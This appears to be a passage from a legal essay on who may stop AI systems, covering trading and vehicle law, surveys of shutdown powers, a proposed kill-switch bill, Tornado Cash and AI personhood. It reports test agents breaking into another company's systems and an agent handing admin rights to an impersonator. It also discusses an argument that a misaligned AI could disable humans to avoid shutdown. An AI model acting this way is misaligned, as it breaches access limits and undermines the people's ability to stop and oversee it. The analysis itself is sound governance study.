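An American case shows how useful such rules can be. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large broker, started using new trading software that its technicians had installed on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a disused function began sending orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, found that in about 45 minutes, while handling 212 small customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty.

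Knight had the right to stop its own software. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC also found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such an incident, so technicians looked for the fault while the software kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the old function started running there too.

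The SEC rule that Knight broke requires brokers with direct market access to have financial risk controls. Like the EU rules, it applies based on what the firm does, so the SEC didn't have to decide whether the software was Knight's agent. Deciding that wouldn't have helped the technicians know when to disconnect it either. A kill function could have reduced the loss, but it would have cancelled only the orders that were still waiting. Completed trades would have been much harder to undo.

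### New roles for self-driving vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created new legal roles to deal with self-driving cars, as the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had recommended. Parliament could instead have extended the existing term "driver" to cover the company behind the car, or kept it for whoever was in the driving seat.

An "authorised self-driving entity", which might be the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who has the protection from prosecution mentioned earlier but must take over when the car signals them to. The car must give enough warning, and the protection ends when the warning period ends. For journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle. The government can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation,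 and it plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

This is the best example of what the classification view can offer, because a passenger who knows she is the user-in-charge can look up what she must do. But Parliament designed each role around a job that somebody has to do, and the licensing rules exist to check that the company can do it. A statute on hospital purchasing could likewise create a licensed operator with staff on call at night, without settling whether the software was an agent.

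### Coverage, trigger and role

The table adds two newer laws, from Vietnam and China, and separates the reason a law covers a system from the event that justifies a stop.

| Law | What the law covers | What triggers a stop | Who can or must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Systems in certain products or meant for listed uses | Reason to think the system presents a risk | The deployer must suspend its own use; an authority can order a withdrawal or recall |
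| Korea's Informatization Act | "Intelligent information technology" | Imminent harm to life or body | Any central agency can ask; the developer, provider or user must normally comply |
| EU algorithmic-trading rules | Trading in which a computer decides details of orders | An emergency, as the firm judges it | The firm; in some cases the exchange |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Vehicles that can safely drive themselves | The car's demand for a human to take over, or a breach of the authorisation rules | The user-in-charge takes over; the government can suspend authorisation |
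| Vietnam's AI law (2026) | AI systems | A serious incident | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall; a state agency can require suspension |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | Services that interact like a person | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct breaches | The provider must limit or stop the service; regulators can order it to stop |

Whether a law applies can depend on how it classifies the system. If a system isn't high-risk, for example, nobody has to suspend it under Article 26(5), however worried they are. Once a law applies, stopping the system usually depends on a danger or a breach, and the duty to act falls on whoever holds a particular role. None of these laws depends on whether the system is an agent, a tool or a representative. The classification view is right that legislators need categories, but they have used others, such as "high-risk".

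### Forty instruments, seven with binding rules

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The seven are the EU's AI Act, two Korean statutes, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. California's rule is narrow, requiring a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of finding out that the licensee has altered the AI system so that it can no longer mark content as AI-generated.

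The other 33 include the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which provide for delaying the development or release of a model but not for halting one already running. They also include thirteen American statutes on companion chatbots. These require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires them to end the conversation.

Even the binding rules tend to treat a system as if it had one off switch. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent: the model, the connections to other services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Interrupting the agent at any one of them leaves something unfinished. If the developer stops the purchasing system's model, for instance, the vendor's program may still carry out instructions it has already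 received. None of the forty instruments specifies the order in which to act, or who may restart the system and on what evidence.

They also don't specify how a system should check who is telling it to stop. In one case Perez describes, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. If anyone could fake a stop command, an outsider could shut down the hospital's system.

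The survey leaves out laws about existing activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. By that test it would also exclude the trading rules and the UK vehicles Act, which contain some of the clearest stopping powers. So the figure of seven in forty is good evidence that lawmakers writing about AI have neglected stopping powers, but it understates how much power the law as a whole gives people to stop AI systems.

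### Who stopped AI systems in practice

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses run by a non-profit, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop a classification scheme, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of those, which left 1,213.

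In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez defines a stop strictly. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez doesn't count that as a stop because the harm was already complete.

Companies decided on 76 of the 241 stops, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay. Government bodies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. In another 34, platforms or infrastructure companies cut off the system, and the remaining 32 came from a cut-off built into the system itself.

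In 340 of the 972 incidents where no stop was used, one was available and somebody could have used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something needed for it was missing. Perez distinguishes cases where the technology was missing from cases where it existed but nobody had the legal authority to make anyone use it.

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
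|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

No institution had the job of suspending COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, even though critics documented its errors and racial skew and defendants challenged it in court. In Hohfeld's terms, the operator in some such cases has the power to stop its own system, but nobody has a claim that it should.

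For autonomous systems the pattern is reversed. In 30 of the 35 incidents where no stop was possible, the technology for one was missing. But 15 of those 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and one involved another kind of system. Only six involved software agents, which is very little evidence about software like the hospital's. A stop was also more common when the system was more autonomous, at 32% of incidents against 18% for systems that weren't agents. Perez can't tell whether this is because people watch such systems more warily or because the systems are more dangerous.

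The 80% is not a reliable rate for AI in general, because the database relies on people reporting harms. An employee who quietly switches off a system before it does any damage will rarely appear in it. The two models' rate of agreement was 80% on what had stopped the system, but only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled the disagreements by reviewing cases personally and applying rules fixed in advance. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, so both models could make the same mistake.

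The finding about missing legal authority is less secure. Perez has no measure of how often the two models agreed on whether a gap was legal or technical. The coding rules also automatically counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, and both models applied that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is a lack of reliable screening software could count many of those cases as technical. The study is better evidence that stops usually come from institutions, because that result doesn't depend on the deepfake rule.

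### Two stops in 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5 with added filters for dangerous subjects. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

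The order was an export-control measure, so whether it applied depended on who was using the models. The government cited a demonstrated way to bypass the filters, but it didn't publish the order, and the order's legal basis remains unclear. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

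Export control let officials act quickly when they had no law made for the purpose. But it was a poor fit for the stated danger, because an American who got past the filters could do as much damage as a foreigner. A European hospital whose purchasing system ran on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight, however well it was working, and so would an American hospital, even though the order wasn't aimed at it. Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after it had trained a new filter to block the bypass. This was a reasonable way to restart, but the parties had to work it out as they went along.

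In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could act because the computers were its own, even though it was neither the agents' principal nor their owner.

This counts against the view that only a principal or an owner can have a right to stop an AI agent. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems and had no authority over the agents on OpenAI's computers.

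The right to keep software out is much less clear when the software hasn't broken in, as with a shopping assistant that a customer has invited. When LinkedIn tried to block hiQ, a company that was copying data from its site, American courts at first ordered LinkedIn to let hiQ continue. LinkedIn eventually won, but on the terms of its contract and more than five years after the dispute began. Perez expects arguments over blocking AI agents to start from cases like this.

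California has since sued OpenAI, which could have prevented the intrusion at its source. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state filed the suit on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The claim concerns OpenAI's conduct as a developer, so the state doesn't need to show that the agents were acting on OpenAI's behalf as an employee would.

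### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives. Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes it as a requirement for developers of the most powerful AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the computing to train a covered system must cost over $100 million, and a company that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

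The Department of Homeland Security would write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and could later challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Defying an emergency order could cost the company $20 million a day. Perez calls this the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system.

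The bill grants this power based on the size of the business and whether an incident has occurred, and both criteria leave gaps. The bill would not cover a small, cheap model that ordered the wrong chemotherapy drugs. Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. Perez adds that the bill sets no time limit on a shutdown order and no conditions for switching the system back on.

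In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to such a power, arguing that the government is very unlikely to be able to use it immediately and more likely to use it wrongly. He also thinks that companies would do no more than the required standard. His point about speed is a good one, since Hugging Face ended the July intrusion before anyone could have told an official who should receive an order. But it is mainly an argument against relying on the government to start a shutdown, because a company that had to maintain a working shutdown mechanism could also use it without waiting for an order.

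On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before that Congress ended in early January. If it didn't pass by then, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider requiring a way to move operations that depend on an AI system to a backup or an earlier version. This less noticed provision would matter most to the hospital. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would similarly have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

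Perez would go further and make hospitals, banks and utilities legally responsible for maintaining a minimum service whenever an AI system stops. A hospital would then have to keep something like an extra week of insulin and a paper order form, whether the developer, the vendor or the government switched off the model.

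## Are there legal statuses that do change who may stop a system?

Some government powers depend on whether a system is property, although the laws on stopping AI systems don't depend on whether it is an agent, a tool or a representative. In November 2024, a US appeals court held that the Treasury couldn't impose sanctions on certain programs because nobody could own them. The ruling didn't change how useful the programs were to criminals, which makes this a hard case for the functional view.

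### Software that nobody owns

Tornado Cash makes cryptocurrency payments difficult to trace. On the Ethereum network, anyone who can match an address to a person can see that person's payments to and from the address. A Tornado Cash user might put 100 ether into a pool with other people's money, receive a secret key, and later use the key to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. One user donated to Ukraine this way because he feared Russian hackers would target him. North Korean hackers used the pools to launder stolen money.

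The pools are "smart contracts", programs on the network that carry out transactions automatically. Their developers could change them until 2020, when they gave up that ability in a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. Since then, nobody has been able to alter or remove at least twenty of the programs, including the pools.

In 2022 the Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from using the pools. The Treasury relied mainly on a 1977 statute that lets the president block "any property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Six users sued. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas noted in its *Order* (2023) that the two sides disagreed on how to characterise Tornado Cash, and ruled for the Treasury. The judge compared the smart contracts to a vending machine, which makes an offer to anyone with a coin.

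The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Writing for the court, Willett (2024) reasoned that property is something people can own, and that owners can normally keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the pools. The owner of a vending machine can unplug it, but Tornado Cash's developers could not "unplug" the pools even if they wanted to stop the North Koreans. The Treasury's regulations counted contracts and services as property, but Willett held that the programs were neither, because a contract needs at least two parties and a service involves human effort. He thought the programs were more like a tool for providing a service.

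This case gives the classification view fair support, because the government's power depended on the word "property". But to decide whether the programs were property, the judges asked who could change them, remove them or keep others from using them, and these are questions about control. The ruling also removed only the government's power to forbid people to use the pools, and did not entitle anyone to have the pools kept running.

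That power was useful even though it couldn't shut the system down. A pool hides money well only if many people use it, so scaring away law-abiding Americans would have made it less useful to North Korea. The legal category therefore blocked a measure that might have served its purpose. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" and left them to Congress, which could create a power based on danger instead of ownership. Governments already have such powers over other things that nobody owns. For example, officials can shoot a rabid fox even though it usually has no owner.

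In March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list. It cited a policy review of sanctions on new technology, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. In its *Notice* (2025), the U.S. Department of the Treasury told the trial court that the case was moot. The users still wanted a ruling, and in April the judge found the sanctions unlawful, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025). Keely (2025) reports in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions* that the judge permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing them.

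Prosecutors also pursued one of the developers, Roman Storm, and in August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that he asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and that prosecutors wanted a second trial on the other charges in October 2026. Even when a court punishes somebody for what he did with software that nobody can stop, it can't give him a way to stop it.

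Levin, McDonald and colleagues point out in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the reasoning doesn't clearly extend to smart contracts that somebody can still change. This creates a bad incentive for developers to put a program beyond the reach of sanctions by giving up control of it. However, some legislation requires smart contracts used by decentralised autonomous organisations, which run partly on such programs, to "be capable of upgrade or amendment", according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*. Developers who comply may bring their programs back within the sanctions power.

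The hospital's purchasing system is more like the vending machine, since the vendor can switch off its servers. But suppose the vendor used an unchangeable smart contract to pay a supplier whenever a scanner recorded a delivery. If the scanner broke and recorded the same box of gloves all night, the hospital could limit its losses only by keeping little money in the account. It would have needed to insist on an off switch before the vendor released the program.

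### A company with no members

Software could also end up without a human owner if it belonged to a company that had none. In 2016 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that US law might already allow this through the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called "members". In his scheme, a founder sets up an LLC and signs an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a program decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving a legal person that has no members and is controlled by the program.

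Matthew Scherer, who examined the LLC statutes of New York and other states, replied that this wouldn't work, but accepted that a version with two companies might. In that version, the founder creates companies A and B, puts the same program in charge of both, makes each a member of the other and withdraws. Each company then still has a member, though no human belongs to either.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted that such companies were possible and wanted legislators to prevent them. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) summarises the objection that such companies would help people evade responsibility, assist crime and weaken democratic control. Brensing thinks rules that make companies disclose their human owners partly address this, although no jurisdiction has legislated specifically against companies run by algorithms. The American disclosure rules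 became weaker in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

Members normally decide when to dissolve an LLC, and a member can ask a court to dissolve it if the business is unlawful. Bayern's company has no members to do either. The model statute that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 days in a row without members, but Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override this rule. With two companies, one could in principle dissolve the other, but the same program would decide for both.

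Outsiders would still have some power over the company. State officials can dissolve a company that doesn't file its reports or pay its fees, though a competent program could file and pay on time. Unpaid creditors could try to force the company into bankruptcy, and in many states the attorney general can ask a court to close a company that breaks the law.

Dissolving the company wouldn't switch off the program either. Like an insolvent hospital's system, the program could keep sending orders until someone cut it off. The firm hosting it might well do that without a court order if the monthly fee stopped coming in.

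Company form therefore changes who may stop a system, because a memberless company has no owners who can decide to close it, as the vendor's owners can. The hospital could still close its own account, and a regulator whose power depended on danger could still act. But nobody inside the company could be relied on to end it, so legislators who want such systems to be stoppable have a good reason to require a human member.

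Brensing proposes that an AI system operate through a limited-purpose company owned by a holding company under human control. Brensing calls the arrangement reversible. A pilot using limited companies in the EU is in development. Brensing also describes a similar proposal by Okuno and Okuno, which uses a "series LLC". A master company would administer the model, and each use would have a legally separate unit with its own assets and debts.

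For the purchasing system, the vendor's directors might close the unit that buys for hospitals and keep the one that schedules nurses. This would end one line of business cleanly and could give creditors some assets to claim. It wouldn't help the pharmacist much, because she has no shares in the holding company and can't wait for its directors to meet.

### Personhood in separate pieces

Whether legal personhood would protect a system more directly may depend on which rights it includes. In *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), the Finnish legal theorist Visa Kurki argues that personhood is a bundle of separate rights, duties and capacities. A newborn baby can own a house and has a claim against anyone who injures it, but can't sell the house. A company can sell a house but can't get married.

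If Kurki is right, a legislature could let the purchasing system hold a bank account and appear as a defendant without giving it any claim against being switched off. Brensing quotes Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who suggest that personhood for AI agents would require assets that a court could seize. Those assets might help a supplier with an unpaid bill, and the hospital's power to stop the system wouldn't have to change.

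Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected to AI personhood in a 2017 paper, arguing that people could use artificial persons to avoid responsibility. Ning and Ding call this "responsibility laundering". People can do this with companies too, as the 1966 American case *Walkovszky v. Carlton* shows. A New York taxi hit a pedestrian. The company that owned it had only two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The pedestrian alleged that Carlton, a shareholder, held shares in ten such companies. New York's highest court held that the complaint, as written, gave no ground for making Carlton pay personally.

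A vendor could try the same by giving each purchasing system 10,000 euros and directing all complaints to the software. It might also object that a shutdown order named the vendor and not the system. This risk is a strong objection to personhood that replaces human responsibility, but a weaker one to a law that adds the system as a defendant and keeps the vendor responsible.

Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) treat personhood as a set of obligations that a society can assign for practical reasons, without first settling whether the system is conscious. They would tailor these obligations to the problem at hand. Brensing explains that they are concerned with orphaned AI systems and systems that have escaped their owners' control.

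If a ship's owner is abroad and won't pay for repairs, the repairer can ask a court to arrest the ship and, if necessary, sell it. American courts traditionally treat the ship itself as the defendant, but this doesn't give it a right to sail. A similar rule for AI systems with no reachable owner could let a court issue an order against the system that every company hosting a copy would have to carry out. This limited legal personality would make the system easier to stop.

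Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Part of this idea already appears in American legislation. *Superintelligence and Law* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act refer to the risk that a model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Neither law has to make the model a person to describe such conduct.

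A duty to obey valid shutdown orders would fit this proposal well, but the system would need a way to identify which orders were valid. If the vendor told it to stop because of an unpaid invoice while the pharmacist told it to keep ordering insulin, a duty to follow the law would not help unless there were a legal rule about whose instruction took priority.

### Rights as a safety measure

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a very different argument, about future systems that can pursue long-term plans and have goals that conflict with human goals. People would have a reason to switch such a system off before it became dangerous, and the system would have a reason to disable them before they could. Salib and Goldstein think this would put both sides in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although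 both would be better off if neither attacked.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace is worth 2 to each side. If only one side attacks, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side gets more by attacking, whether the other stays peaceful (3 instead of 2) or attacks (1 instead of 0), so both attack.

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for civil wrongs. People and AI systems could then trade, and both would lose future profits if they fought. If trade raises the value of peace from 2 to 4, a side whose opponent stays peaceful gets 4 by staying peaceful too and only 3 by attacking. They think a right against needless harm, such as some animals have, would do little for human safety because it wouldn't create gains from trade.

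This is a serious argument for changing a system's status, and it doesn't require the system to be conscious. But in the example, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, getting 1 instead of 0. Trade only removes the reason to attack a peaceful opponent, so each side still has to believe that the other will stay peaceful.

Accepting the argument could also make a system harder to stop. Money gives a system little reason to cooperate if its developer can delete it at any time, so people might have to promise not to switch it off without good cause. A developer who discovered a dangerous fault might then hesitate to shut the system down. The system could meanwhile spend its earnings on more computing power. A pause that left the system's property intact would fit the proposal better than deletion, but people would still be giving up some control in the hope of being safer.

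None of this justifies giving today's purchasing system a bank account. The system mostly follows the hospital's instructions, and the hospital can already stop it without provoking a conflict.

### Laws that propose or deny personhood

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots. Under it, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for paying for the damage they caused. In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, opposed any such status, arguing that makers would have less reason to prevent harm if the robot were liable. The Commission never proposed the status, and by 2020 Parliament said that AI systems had no legal personality.

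The 2017 resolution also contained a model licence for robot designers, with a requirement to include "kill switches", but Parliament didn't specify who should be allowed to use them. Parliament evidently saw no conflict between proposing that robots might one day be persons and proposing that their designers should be able to turn them off.

Several American states have ruled out personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law denies it to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023. Utah passed a law in 2024 with a longer list that includes plants, the weather and astronomical objects. Ning and Ding regard the Idaho and Utah laws as reactive and prefer a range of intermediate statuses. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers.

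The Idaho, North Dakota and Utah laws make it much harder for a system to go to court in its own name and object to a shutdown, but they don't specify who may shut it down. If the hospital, the vendor and the developer were all in Idaho and disagreed about stopping the purchasing system, they would still have to look at their contracts and other laws.

Denying personhood doesn't rule out all legal protection. Idaho law denies personhood to animals but also makes cruelty to them a crime. The legislature could similarly forbid people to treat an AI system in certain ways.

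### Stopping persons, protecting property

In 1907 New York's health authorities detained Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid without being ill. She was a full legal person, and she asked a court to free her but lost. The authorities released her in 1910 on condition that she give up cooking. Five years later, after an outbreak at a maternity hospital, they found her cooking there under another name. They kept her in quarantine until she died in 1938.

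The authorities stopped Mallon and set conditions for her return to work even though she was a person, but they had to give a court reasons for holding her. Companies are also legal persons, but they have even less protection. In Britain, the government can ask a court to wind up a company in the public interest even if it can pay its debts. The company can oppose this, but not on the grounds that closing it down is like killing someone.

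Calling an AI system a legal "person" does not imply that it must keep running. At most, that status may allow the system to object, and the strength of the objection depends on what the person stands to lose. A human being in quarantine loses her liberty. A company feels nothing when a court closes it, though its workers, owners and customers may lose a great deal.

Animals can be property and still have legal protection. Under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which applies in England and Wales, an owner who causes a dog unnecessary suffering commits a crime. But the Act doesn't forbid an owner to have a healthy dog put down humanely. It protects the dog's interest in avoiding pain much more than any interest it has in staying alive. Similarly, even an AI system that could suffer might have a claim to a painless shutdown but no claim against being shut down.

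Legal category can still matter when someone asks a court for help. In 2022 campaigners asked New York's highest court to release Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, through habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention. The court refused by five votes to two. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve proper care, but held that habeas corpus protects only the liberty of human beings. Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, pointed out that courts had once used it to free enslaved people, whom the law treated as property.

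The case of Happy the elephant is probably the best evidence for the classification view. The judges agreed that Happy had interests, but her legal category prevented the court from considering whether those interests justified her release. The legislature could have created a different procedure for elephants, but that possibility didn't help Happy.

### If a system had interests of its own

Brensing separates moral status, or what people owe an entity, from legal agency, or whether it can hold rights, bear duties or make contracts. An animal may have only moral status and a company has only legal agency, while an AI system could in principle have either, both or neither. Brensing's proposal covers only legal agency, which a government can grant on conditions and later take back.

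Suppose a legislature made the purchasing system a person, although it had no experiences and nothing could be good or bad for it. As with companion robots, any protection against shutdown would then exist for the benefit of humans, who could hold the claim themselves. If researchers instead found good evidence that the system suffered when someone halted it mid-task, it would still be property, but the pharmacist would have a reason to stop it differently, perhaps by letting it finish a step first.

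After a review found strong evidence that crabs, lobsters and octopuses are sentient, Britain's Parliament included them in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which set up a committee to report on whether ministers take proper account of animals' welfare. The animals' legal category did not change, so a lobster in a restaurant tank is still the restaurant's property.

Even if an AI system had interests, they would be harder to identify. A pause might be more like a dreamless sleep than a death if the developer kept the model's weights and could start it again. Deleting every copy would be more serious. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because of uncertainty about the models' welfare. The promise didn't require Anthropic to decide whether its models were persons, and the company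 could still withdraw them from use.

A system's statements about its feelings are poor evidence of whether it has any, because developers train models on human writing and can train them to express or deny feelings. A purchasing system might also learn to complain if staff leave it running when it does. If the system is ordering the wrong drug, the pharmacist should be able to pause it at once without first assessing whether it has feelings, as health officials could detain Mallon before a court had heard her case.

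Permanent deletion could wait for a hearing if there were good evidence that the system had interests. Someone would have to speak for it, as a guardian does for a child. The vendor and the hospital would be poor choices, because the vendor earns money while the system runs and the hospital might save money by getting rid of it.
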